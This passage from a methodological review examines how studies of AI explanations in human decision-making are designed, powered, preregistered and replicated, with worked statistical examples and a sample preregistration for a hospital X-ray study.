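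The reversal in preferences is too large to attribute to chance. The share of participants who preferred examples fell by 25 percentage points between the experiments, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 7 points. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

The researchers argue that a proxy task forces people to study the AI's explanation because they cannot answer without it, while people making their own decision can skip it. Workers on the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, which may be why they liked them less. Workers on the real task may have avoided that effort by accepting the AI's answer.

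A small third study fits this account. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. But they were mostly graduate students in a laboratory, so the difference in participants could also explain their preference.

The two main experiments differed in more than the task. Workers earned $2 for about 7 minutes of the proxy task and $5 for about 10 minutes of the real one, and they were not randomly assigned to one or the other. The comparison therefore shows that results from this proxy task did not carry over to this decision, but it doesn't show exactly why.

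Trust and accuracy moved together when the team compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's answer. Those who saw explanations trusted the AI more (3.56 against 3.17) and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%, p = 0.02). That p-value treats about 2,000 answers as if each came from a different person. If people's true accuracy varied as much as in the previous section's example, it would be about 0.04. The ratings were wrong when the team compared one explanation with another. Kayser's doctors showed the same problem when they ranked written explanations highly despite being misled by them.

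Proxy tasks and ratings cannot replace a test of decisions, but they are still useful for what they measure directly. An engineer looking for faults in a model needs to predict its behaviour, and a company needs to know whether customers will tolerate its product.

### Seeing the advice first or answering first

In a one-step procedure, participants see the case and the AI's advice together, as in the model case by Alufaisan and colleagues. In a two-step procedure, such as Wang and Yin's, they answer alone, see the advice, and then give a final answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) coded the procedures behind the 370 results in Vaccaro's 2024 synthesis. People saw the advice while deciding in 236 of these results and answered before seeing it in 114.

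The two-step procedure gives researchers more information. In a one-step experiment, a participant who gives the same answer as the AI may have followed it or may have thought so already, and researchers can't tell which without an answer given before the participant saw the AI's.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes their behaviour. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who answered first agreed with the AI less often. In the 2025 study's own two-step data, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to abandon it. That may protect them from bad advice, but it may also make them ignore good advice.

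In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 participants first judged 16 cases without AI, then judged the same cases in a new order with AI advice and explanations. This gave the researchers each person's unaided answer without asking for it just before the advice appeared. Participants often didn't notice that the cases were repeats, but the design might not work with more memorable cases.

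The explanation group and the AI-only group follow the same procedure, so either version allows a fair comparison, but the result may apply only to that procedure. If a product will show advice immediately, a two-step experiment could underestimate how often its explanations mislead people.

### Long runs of similar cases

Participants usually judge many similar cases in one sitting; the median in Berger's data was 30. People might become careless partway through, and the procedure would then cause some of the overreliance that researchers report.

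*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 47 people who matched 50 short biographies to professions. Some did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, through links sent to their phones. In each group, some people saw the AI's prediction with highlighted words as an explanation, and the rest saw only the prediction. Every block of five contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the team could track overreliance through the series.

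In the single session, acceptance of wrong advice rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, according to the fitted trend. The time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. The team randomised the order of the cases, so harder cases at the end cannot explain the trend.

Splitting the series into short sessions did not clearly help. When Zhang and colleagues compared each person's overall overreliance, the single-session and short-session groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.21). A separate analysis found significantly more overreliance in the short sessions, but it used each group's average in each block. All ten averages for a group came from the same dozen or so people, so a few trusting individuals could have raised all of them.

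The experiment therefore shows that overreliance grew during the series. It does not show that long series cause the overreliance found in other studies, because people may come to trust an AI as they use it, however the sessions are arranged. The short sessions were also a poor remedy for fatigue, because participants complained that there were too many of them.

Whether a long series of cases is unrealistic depends on the task. A radiologist may read dozens of scans in a shift, whereas someone choosing a mortgage may consult an AI once. Researchers can randomise the order of cases and report early and late results separately, so readers can use whichever results are closer to their own setting.

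### Errors, deadlines and pay

Researchers often make the AI wrong more often than it would be in use. Chen and colleagues showed people an AI that was right on 62.5% of cases, although their two models had scored 80.8% and 75.4% in testing. They picked extra errors from a good model because a worse model would have made unrealistic mistakes and given unrealistic explanations. Spillner and colleagues made a larger reduction. They asked people to predict which students would drop out of university, a task where simple models got more than 95% of cases right, and held the AI's accuracy down to 73%. This gave them enough errors to study, but people using the more accurate system would have had much less reason to check it.

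Time limits may favour some explanations over others, and they probably disadvantage long ones most. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the evidence and the explanation disappeared after a set time and participants had to decide. The limit was the same for everyone, so the experiment cannot show what difference it made. Spillner's study had no such limit, and people who saw explanations as text took four times as long over their final answer as people who saw none. Highlighting the same information in the data table only doubled the time. A tight deadline could make text look useless even if it helps people who have time to read it.

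Pay affects whether checking the AI is worthwhile. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) paid people 5 cents for each product review they correctly classified as positive or negative, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right and $1 if they got more than 95%. The AI was right on 42 of 50 reviews, so anyone who copied it would fall four correct answers short of the first bonus. Even so, explanations did not improve accuracy on beer reviews (88% with the standard explanation and 89% without). They raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

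Many experiments pay much less for careful work. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) paid 4 cents per correct decision in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, where the AI was right two times in three. By the formula in the previous section, checking its advice was worth about 1.3 cents, or roughly five seconds of work at the study's rate of pay. In Berger's data, 141 of the 370 results came with no information about incentives, so a reader cannot do this calculation for them.

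### Whether people learn the right answer

Alufaisan's participants learned after every case whether they had been right. This feedback might have taught them when to distrust the AI, leaving the explanation with nothing to add (see the first section). Berger and colleagues propose instead that feedback makes explanations useful, because people learn which explanations accompany good advice.

They tested this by reanalysing Vaccaro's data. Their outcome, synergy, is the performance of the person and AI together minus the performance of whichever does better alone. The table gives the average standardised difference for each kind of experiment, each with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the effect with 95% probability, given the statistical model).

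| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

Among results with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher where people got feedback (0 to 0.94). Among results without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. A December 2025 version of the paper was titled *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. The August 2026 version has a more careful title, and the team describes the results as correlational.

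The caution is necessary because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. As with Vaccaro's comparison of experiments with and without explanations, other differences between the studies could explain the results. The direction of the results stayed the same when the team added other study characteristics to the analysis one at a time. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the influence of characteristics that nobody recorded or of several acting together.

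The evidence for explanations with feedback is also limited. It consists of 24 results, and by the team's list, only four of the ten studies with feedback included explanations. In one of them, Alufaisan's, people with explanations did much worse than the AI on both datasets, so it cannot be the source of the positive average. Another, Bansal's, is a more likely source, because people working with the AI outperformed the AI alone. But the explanations did not cause that success, because people also outperformed the AI without them. On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for unaided people.

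Berger's analysis is therefore a good reason to test feedback and explanations together, but it does not show that adding feedback would make explanations work. It also does not estimate what an explanation adds to AI advice, because synergy compares the human-AI pair with either the human or the AI alone, whichever performs better.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether the effect of explanations depends on outcome feedback in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. They asked people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They randomly assigned both feedback and explanations in two experiments, one with 800 Mechanical Turk workers and the other with 711 people from Prolific. Feedback made people move their predictions further towards the AI's. Explanations had no reliable effect on how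 far people moved their predictions or on accuracy, and their effect did not clearly depend on feedback in either experiment.

These results count against both the theory that feedback makes explanations redundant and the theory that it makes them useful, but they do not rule out either. Participants had only 12 couples to learn from, and each outcome taught them little because whether two people want to meet again is hard to predict even with a good explanation. The same experiment with more cases and a more predictable task would be a stronger test of Berger's idea.

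The feedback participants receive also limits where a result applies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know, and may wait a long time to learn whether financial or dietary advice was good. An experiment that corrects people after every answer could make them seem better at judging an AI than they are in everyday use.

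### Whether anyone read the explanation

Spillner and colleagues set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants had hardly looked at them. In part of the study, the team hid an instruction inside an explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer on that case. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

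The 87% figure overstates the problem. The instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the answer every participant had already given, so nobody had much reason to read on. People took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. They also seem to have taken the task seriously, since those who answered quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer.

Explanations can influence people who barely read them. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants were more likely to switch to the AI's answer if it came with a text or bar chart explanation than if it came with none. Text explanations persuaded participants with no experience of AI but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. In that group, 77% of those who saw text switched when the AI was right and 73% switched when it was wrong.

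A null result can mean that people read the explanation and it did not help, so it needs different content. It can also mean that they did not read it, perhaps because of the interface or the incentives. People who skip an explanation also dilute its average effect. If only one in three reads it, the experiment needs about nine times as many participants to detect the benefit as it would if everyone read it.

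Researchers can require participants to read the explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted before they could give a final answer. If a study with this requirement finds no effect, the reason can't be that participants skipped the explanation. But the requirement brings back the problem with proxy tasks, because people using a real system can ignore the explanation.

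Randomly assigning participants to three groups is better than comparing those who chose to read the explanation with those who did not, since careful people are probably more accurate anyway. The first group sees the AI's output without an explanation, the second may read the explanation, and the third must read it. The second group's results show the effect of offering an explanation, and the third's show the effect it could have if people paid attention. Logging the time spent on each screen takes little effort and helps to interpret both results.

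### Why accuracy alone can hide an effect

The invented figures in the first section showed how accuracy can stay flat while people follow more of both right and wrong advice. Jakubik's experiment found nearly that pattern when 121 people decided whether to lend money to 12 applicants. The AI's recommendation was right for eight of the applicants. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the predicted financial result of lending and of refusing. The table gives the average number of applications per person.

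| | AI-only | With predicted results |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 8 | 6.4 (79.8%) | 6.7 (83.8%) |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 4 | 2.5 (62.0%) | 2.8 (70.9%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 12 | 7.9 (65.9%) | 7.9 (65.5%) |

People with the explanation followed about 0.3 more pieces of right advice and 0.4 more pieces of wrong advice, so their accuracy stayed almost the same. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, a simple measure of how well they tell the two apart, shrank from 18 points to 13. This was a small pilot study and the rise in overreliance was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so it illustrates the problem but does not prove that such explanations cause it.

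As with Xu's written explanations, the overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. Jakubik's model was right 85% of the time in testing. If people responded the same way to an AI with that accuracy, the explanation would raise their own accuracy by about 2 points. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one might still be worse off with the explanation.

Accuracy can also rise without people getting better at spotting errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, so they did not protect against the AI's mistakes. Accuracy improved because most of the advice was right.

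*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports accuracy of 58% with the AI's recommendation alone and 60% when the display also showed which features mattered, a nonsignificant difference. Agreement with wrong recommendations was 77% without these explanations and 92% with them (p = 0.02). However, only one in five cases had a wrong recommendation, so these agreement estimates depend on very few cases.

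When answers are numbers, people can follow advice partway. Ahn and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

If someone first gives a couple a 40% chance of a second date, then moves to 60% after seeing the AI's estimate of 80%, their weight of advice is 0.5. This measures what people do with the advice rather than what they say about it, but it does not show whether they were right to do it. Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both of Ahn's experiments, while accuracy improved by about half as much in the first and not significantly in the second. Some people overshot the AI's estimate and others moved away from it, which made their predictions worse.

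This is why the checklist in the previous section includes separate results for right and wrong advice. If the procedure has two steps, the paper should also report how often people were right before they saw the advice. It can report trust ratings alongside these figures, and the cases where the two don't match are often the interesting ones.

### Control and realism

Many researchers would defend artificial procedures as necessary for a clean causal test. In a hospital, doctors who use explanations may differ from those who don't, their cases may vary in difficulty, and nobody may ever learn the right diagnosis. An online experiment with fixed cases and a simulated AI avoids these problems.

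This is a good defence of random assignment and of treating both groups alike, but does not justify any particular procedure. An experiment in which nobody gets feedback is as well controlled as one in which everybody does, and each can estimate the effect of explanations under its own conditions. When two procedures are equally easy to run, researchers should choose the one closer to the setting they want to describe.

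Some artificial choices are still worth making. A study of overreliance needs more errors than a good AI would produce, and a study of whether people can use an explanation at all may reasonably force them to read it. But it is a mistake to present the results as estimates of what would happen in ordinary use. All 370 results in Berger's data came from laboratory or online settings, so even a very precise average of them would not settle what happens in ordinary use.

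Researchers who suspect that a procedure matters can also randomise it, as Ahn and colleagues did with feedback. They can then test an objection about realism by measuring whether the procedure changes the effect, although detecting a difference in an effect between two procedures takes many more participants than detecting the effect in one.

In the hospital from the earlier sections, emergency doctors would see the AI's finding as soon as they opened an X-ray and would seldom learn the true diagnosis before the next patient arrived, so the experiment should show advice immediately and give no feedback. If the hospital is also considering a rule that doctors record their own reading before seeing the AI's, it could test this two-step procedure by assigning half of the doctors to it.

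## Fixing the sample size and the analysis in advance

The hospital has chosen its participants, X-rays and procedure. Before anyone sees the data, it should also decide how many doctors to test and how to analyse their answers. If it tests too few doctors, it will usually miss a real effect, and will exaggerate the effect if it does find one. If it chooses its analysis after seeing the results, it can easily mistake chance for an effect of explanations.

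### How many people a small effect needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and treat p < 0.05 as significant. With two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *g*².

An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect lies 0.84 standard errors beyond that point, 80% of estimates will be significant.

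The average gain from explanations in Haag's meta-analysis was a *g* of 0.09, and for an effect of that size the formula gives about 1,940 people per group. At $4 each, the 3,880 crowd workers needed for two groups would cost about $15,500 before platform fees, which a well-funded team could afford. Recruiting that many radiologists is not feasible, given that Gaube's team could recruit only 106. The formula also assumes that the experiment has enough different cases, and adding people cannot make up for having too few.

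It is better for a team to aim for the smallest effect that would change a decision, which does not have to be 0.09. An effect of 0.09 is a gain of about 1 point, which may not justify the time doctors spend reading explanations. Detecting a gain of 3 points (a *g* of 0.3 if accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points) takes about 175 people per group. Effects from pilots or earlier small studies are poor targets because they are often much too large.

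### Why small studies exaggerate

The table shows what happens when the true effect is 0.09 and researchers notice only significant results. The last column does not distinguish between estimated gains and losses.

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant *g* | Average significant *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 15% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 1,940 | 80% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

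With 50 people per group, as in the model case by Alufaisan's team, the standard error is 0.2, so an estimate has to reach 0.39 in either direction to be significant. Any significant estimate would therefore be more than four times the size of the true effect, and about one in nine would point the wrong way, suggesting that explanations do harm.

Suppose a journal publishes one of the lucky results, with a *g* of 0.48. A second team recruits 68 people per group to have 80% power to detect an effect of that size. Its real chance of a significant gain is about 8%, so the replication will very likely fail. The effect exists and both teams ran their experiments correctly, but readers may still conclude that explanations do not work, or look for a difference between the two samples to account for the disagreement.

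Low power also raises the share of significant results that are false. Suppose researchers test 200 explanations, of which half do nothing and half have a true effect of 0.09. At the 5% level, about 5 of the 100 useless explanations will look effective or harmful. With 50 people per group, only about 7 of the 100 that work will reach significance, so about 40% of the significant results will be false. With 1,940 people per group, the share falls to about 6%.

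*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for novel causal claims, which raises the required sample from 1,940 people per group to about 3,290. This would remove many false positives, but it works well only with larger samples. A study with 50 people per group would need a *g* of at least 0.56 to reach significance, so the small studies that passed would overestimate the effect even more.

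### The open choices in an explanation study

Even a large experiment can give misleading results if the team decides how to analyse it after seeing the data. The table lists some choices that a typical study leaves open. Covariates are characteristics that the analysis adjusts for.

| Choice | Options a team could defend |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy, overreliance, trust, decision time |
| People compared | Everyone, novices only, experts only |
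| Exclusions | Nobody, people who failed an attention check, people who answered very fast |
| Cases counted | All, all but the first ten, only those with wrong advice |
| Covariates | None, unaided accuracy, age and education |

These options allow 324 different analyses of the same data. A few of them are enough to cause trouble. Suppose an explanation does nothing at all. A single test of accuracy has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the team also tests novices and experts separately, and each makes up half of the sample, the chance that at least one of the three tests is significant is about 11.5%. If it does the same for trust and decision time, and the three outcomes are unrelated, the chance rises to

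1 − (1 − 0.115)³ = 31%.

Other choices raise the risk of a false positive by less, because the analyses share most of their data. Choosing between keeping everyone and dropping an inattentive fifth of the sample raises the risk only from 5% to about 7%. But these smaller increases add to the larger ones.

Researchers can arrive at a false positive without running hundreds of tests or intending to deceive. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes a researcher who is disappointed by a null result and then notices that the hypothesis holds after adjusting for a covariate or in one subgroup. Each step feels like learning from the data. In a study of AI explanations, researchers can easily think of a reason afterwards why only novices, or only experts, should benefit.

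Language models add more choices for researchers to make before an experiment starts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which is about experiments on AI systems themselves, warns that researchers may try many models, prompts and settings and report only a few. The same can happen when a team tries several prompts for writing explanations. It is good practice to compare the prompts in a pilot, but not to run the full experiment with each one and report only the one that worked.

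### Exclusions also change whom a result describes

Even a reasonable, unbiased exclusion rule that is fixed in advance can limit whom a result applies to. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a computer model of how people reason with feature attribution explanations. To test it, they recruited people through Prolific to predict an AI's outputs on wines, incomes or forests. After a tutorial, participants answered questions testing their understanding of the display. The researchers kept 335 people and excluded 165, or one in three. They note that two earlier studies kept similar shares, 71% and 76%.

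The screening suited their purpose, since someone who cannot read the display reveals little about how people reason with it. A further 14.2% of participants seemed to answer at random, so the team excluded them from the comparison of reasoning strategies but kept them in other analyses. The findings on strategies therefore describe roughly 290 of the original 500 people.

A company deciding whether to add such explanations to a product has a different question, because it cannot turn away the third of its customers who would fail the quiz. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 3 points among people who pass and does nothing for the rest. The average gain among all customers is then 2 points. If the explanation instead confuses those who fail and lowers their accuracy by 3 points, the average gain is 1 point. An experiment that excluded people who failed the quiz would find a 3-point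 gain in both cases, which is accurate for the people it tested.

Researchers can limit this problem by reporting how many people failed the quiz and, where possible, letting them continue so that a second analysis can include everyone. If the quiz is about the explanation, only the explanation group can take it, so the main analysis should keep everyone.

### A preregistration, item by item

A preregistration is a dated public record of the hypotheses, sample size and analysis, made before the researchers see the data. Two widely used sites are AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework (OSF). AsPredicted has nine questions and produces a short time-stamped document. The OSF's standard form also covers items such as a stopping rule and a plan for missing data. The hospital could answer the AsPredicted questions as follows.

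1. Existing data: None. Medical students have tried out the X-rays, and the analysis will not include their answers.
2. Question: Do written explanations change how often emergency doctors accept the AI's wrong findings? The team predicts no direction, because an explanation could expose an error or make it more convincing.
3. Main outcome: The share of wrong findings that doctors accept. A finding is wrong if a panel of three radiologists, working without the AI, disagrees with it. Accuracy on all X-rays is a secondary outcome, and trust ratings are exploratory.
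4. Conditions: Every doctor judges 40 X-rays with the AI's finding alone and 40 others with the finding and a written explanation. Software randomises the order of the conditions and which X-rays appear in each.
5. Analysis: One two-sided test at the 5% level, from a model that treats doctors and X-rays as random factors and lets the effect vary across both. The team will report the difference in percentage points with a 95% interval.
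6. Exclusions: None once a doctor has judged the first X-ray. A second analysis will leave out answers given in under five seconds, to show whether they matter.
7. Sample size: 80 doctors. The AI is wrong on 24 of the 80 X-rays each doctor sees, and the software draws these from a pool of 120. Recruitment ends at 80 doctors or after six months, and nobody will compare the conditions before then.
8. Anything else: The version of the AI, the prompt that produces the explanations, and a comparison of junior and senior doctors, which is exploratory.
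9. Title: Written explanations and wrong AI findings in emergency chest X-rays.

The seventh answer needs a calculation behind it. Assume that the explanation's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across doctors and 15 across X-rays, that X-rays differ in difficulty by 20 points, and that chance variation in a single answer is 45 points, as in the section on tasks. With 960 judgements of wrong findings in each condition, the standard error is

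√(10²/80 + 15²/120 + 2 × (45² + 20²)/960) = 2.9 points.

The experiment has 80% power to detect a change of about 8 points, which is 2.8 times the standard error (2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84). Kayser's doctors were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps when the AI was wrong. The hospital would detect a difference of that size only a little more than half the time. If it knows this before the experiment, it can choose to accept the low power, find more doctors or ask each to judge more X-rays.

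### A preregistered series that repeated its own tests

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom could take part only once. The final version appeared in 2021 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction (HCI).

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. The model used either two features or all eight. Some participants saw the weights, which made the model "clear", while others saw only its prediction, as in an AI-only condition. The team designed the versions to give the same predictions for all but one of the apartments in the first three experiments, so differences in behaviour came from how the model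 looked.

The team expected people to be best at predicting the output of the clear model with two features, and to follow that model more closely than the hidden one with eight. It also expected the groups to differ in how well they corrected bad predictions, but did not predict which would do better. To test this, the team included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high.

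The table shows the results for the last two expectations. "Yes" means a significant difference.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was new | Followed the clear, simple model more? | Corrected the overpriced apartment less with a clear model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | First test | No (p = 0.50) | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | No (p = 0.63) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
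| 3 | 1,000 | People answered before seeing the model | No (p = 0.38) | No (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about odd apartments | Not tested | Yes without the warning (p < 0.001), no with it (p = 0.996) |

In both experiments that tested this, people were best at predicting the output of the clear, simple model. But 7 of the team's 13 registered hypotheses were not supported, including the one that people would treat advice differently if it came from a "human expert". Another 2 held for only one of the two odd apartments used to test them. Without the public record, a team could have left out several of these hypotheses or claimed to have predicted the surprising harm from clear models.

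The team used a small pilot to work out how many people the first experiment needed to detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model. Across the first three experiments, about 600 people saw the clear, simple model and 600 saw the hidden, complex one. By the rule of thumb for standard errors, groups of this size make it unlikely that the two differed by much more than 0.2 in how closely they followed the model, though a difference of 0.09 remains possible.

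An unplanned result shows why repeating a test matters. In the first experiment, people said they were more confident in the clear, simple model (*d* = 0.23, a measure nearly identical to *g*, p < 0.001). The team had not registered a hypothesis about this and reported it as a later analysis. In the nearly identical second experiment, the difference was 0.07 and not significant. Chance could explain the gap between the two figures, so the first result was not necessarily false, but it is too uncertain to base a product on.

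Preregistration does not make every conclusion sound. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the warning about odd apartments eliminated the harm from clear models. Like the claim about Gaube's physicians, this rests on one significant and one nonsignificant result, not on a test of the difference between them. A rough test of that difference, based on their published statistics, supports their conclusion for the original overpriced apartment (p of about 0.01) but not for a second, even stranger apartment (p of about 0.2). The warning did improve people's own estimates for both.

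The series also needed pilot testing, which a preregistration form could not replace. In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's estimate. Those with the clear, simple model soon learned its weights, and their first estimates, which were meant to be independent, drifted towards its predictions. The team therefore had people estimate all 12 prices before introducing the model.

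Preregistration guards against false positives, but it does not broaden the sample or the task. These experiments make it very likely that showing crowd workers the model's weights led them to miss its mistake on a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. But all the evidence about such mistakes comes from three odd apartments and one kind of model. Preregistration does not help establish whether a doctor reading an explanation of an X-ray would make the same error.

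### How common preregistration is in the field

In *HARK no more* (2018), Cockburn and colleagues urged HCI researchers to preregister their experiments. The title refers to "hypothesising after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis suggested by the data as if it had come first. They expected preregistration to spread and the share of significant results to fall.

Preregistration spread slowly at CHI. Pang, Reinecke and Just (2022), in *Apéritif*, searched the 2,874 papers published there from 2018 to 2021 and found that 32 (1.1%) had a working link to a preregistration. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, read random samples of CHI papers and found that none of the 118 from 2017 and 7 of the 127 from 2022 were preregistered.

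The 2022 figure is about 6%, but it understates uptake where preregistration is most useful. Only 27 of those 127 papers set out to test hypotheses, and if all seven preregistered papers were among them, the rate for such studies was about a quarter. The figures are also four years old and cover HCI as a whole, not just explanation experiments.

There is little sign so far of the expected fall in significant results. Pang and colleagues found that only 2 of 32 preregistered CHI studies that used significance tests reported nonsignificant findings. Preregistration makes it harder to manufacture a positive result, but reviewers may still reject null results.

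In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before the researchers collect data, so the result cannot affect the decision. Reviewers can also object to a small sample or a missing AI-only condition while there is still time to fix it. As of January 2023, more than 300 journals offered this format, but according to Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues, none was an HCI journal.

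Preregistration uptake is low partly because some researchers misunderstand it. In *Embracing Transparency* (2024), a study of early-career HCI researchers, seven participants said that only research with a hypothesis needs preregistration, and one believed that it forbids any later change of method. Another participant saw some value in a dated plan, but not enough to justify the effort.

### Objections to preregistration

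Many analysis plans are too vague to restrict anyone. Pang's team judged only 25 of 43 plans detailed enough to follow. One plan called for a test of significant difference but didn't specify which test, and another set a target of 40 to 60 participants with no justification. A team following the second plan could check the results after 40 people and continue only if the results were disappointing, which raises the risk of a false positive. Teams can avoid this vagueness by writing down the rule, as in the hospital's seventh answer, or by registering the analysis code.

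Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. Pang's team found inconsistencies between 45 of 47 preregistrations and the resulting papers, and only 3 of the 31 papers involved reported all of their inconsistencies. Some changes were small, such as giving people a few more trials than planned, and others were serious, such as testing 50 people instead of 120. One researcher in the team's survey had changed a plan and then left the link to the preregistration out of the submission.

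Researchers are often right to change a registered plan. Salehzadeh Niksirat's team had registered a standard test for comparing two percentages, then found that it was unreliable for percentages near 0 or 100, so they used a better method and reported the change. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, call preregistration "a plan, not a prison" for this reason. Preregistration offers protection because readers and reviewers can compare the plan with the paper, but they have to do this themselves. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool to help with this.

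A more fundamental objection is that preregistration does not fix weak theory. A researcher can register the hypothesis that explanations will change trust, find a difference in either direction and count it as a success. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team had a hypothesis of this kind, about correcting mistakes, in their first experiment and replaced it in the second with a specific prediction that could fail. The behavioural scientist Collins makes a similar complaint in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, where he says he thinks theory in psychology is still often weak despite the spread of preregistration. Preregistration does make a vague theory easier to spot.

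Exploratory and qualitative studies fit the format less well. Before their main experiment, the CoAX researchers listened to 20 students think aloud to learn how people reason with explanations, and had no hypothesis to register. Besançon and colleagues suggest that such studies can still record what the researchers expect to find, so that readers can tell which findings were unexpected. Meyer, one of the co-authors, disagrees about design research. She argues that its methods change as the work proceeds, and that preregistration could impose the standards of hypothesis testing on work with other aims. That is a good reason not to require preregistration everywhere, but it doesn't justify skipping it in an experiment that compares two groups and reports a p-value.

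The evidence that preregistration makes results more likely to replicate is poor. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported on 16 new findings from studies that had used preregistration, large samples and open methods. Other laboratories tried to replicate each one, and 86% of the replications were significant in the expected direction. Spiegeloog's *Shall we do it Again?* (2024), a magazine article by two psychology students, recounts the dispute that followed. Critics preferred to count a replication as successful if it fell within the range the original result implied, and 71% did. They also pointed out that the team had not preregistered its central claim, that these practices improve replication. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

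Even without these problems, the study could not have isolated the effect of preregistration. All 16 findings came from studies that used several good practices at once, and the study had no comparison group without them. Large samples alone could explain a high replication rate, as the power calculations above suggest.

Pang and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that looks stronger. The share of clinical trials with a significant result fell from 57% to 8% after registration became a requirement. This comparison is between earlier and later trials, so other changes may have contributed. The best argument for preregistration is still that choosing among several analyses after seeing the data raises the chance of a false positive.

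## Repeating a study: shared materials, direct repeats and multi-site replication

Preregistration makes false positives less likely, but it cannot show whether a particular published result is one. The most direct way to find out is to run the study again. Studies of AI explanations are harder to repeat than most psychology studies, because a second team needs the original AI's output as well as the instructions and questionnaires.

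### What a second team needs

Rerunning the original analysis takes only the data and the analysis code. Repeating the experiment with new people takes the instructions, the test cases, the AI's prediction and explanation for each case, and the software that displayed them.

A team that wants to repeat the Census half of the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues can easily get Census records, but it also needs to know which records and anchor rules participants saw. Without those details, it could run only a conceptual replication, and a different result would be hard to interpret.

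The AI system is the part of a study most likely to become unavailable. Companies withdraw old language models, and a newer version may give different answers and explanations. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by saving every prediction and explanation that participants saw. In most of these experiments, people respond to fixed text or pictures, so a second team can show the saved versions without running the model. Saved output is not enough when participants can ask the AI follow-up questions, because every conversation is different. A team planning such a study would do better to use a model it can download and keep.

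Privacy can also prevent sharing. The hospital from the earlier sections probably could not publish its patients' X-rays. It might also have to withhold its doctors' ages and specialties, because colleagues could use these to work out who gave which answers. It could test doctors on X-rays from a public collection instead, which would make a repeat much easier, but those X-rays may differ from the ones its doctors see at night.

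### How often an outsider can rerun the analysis

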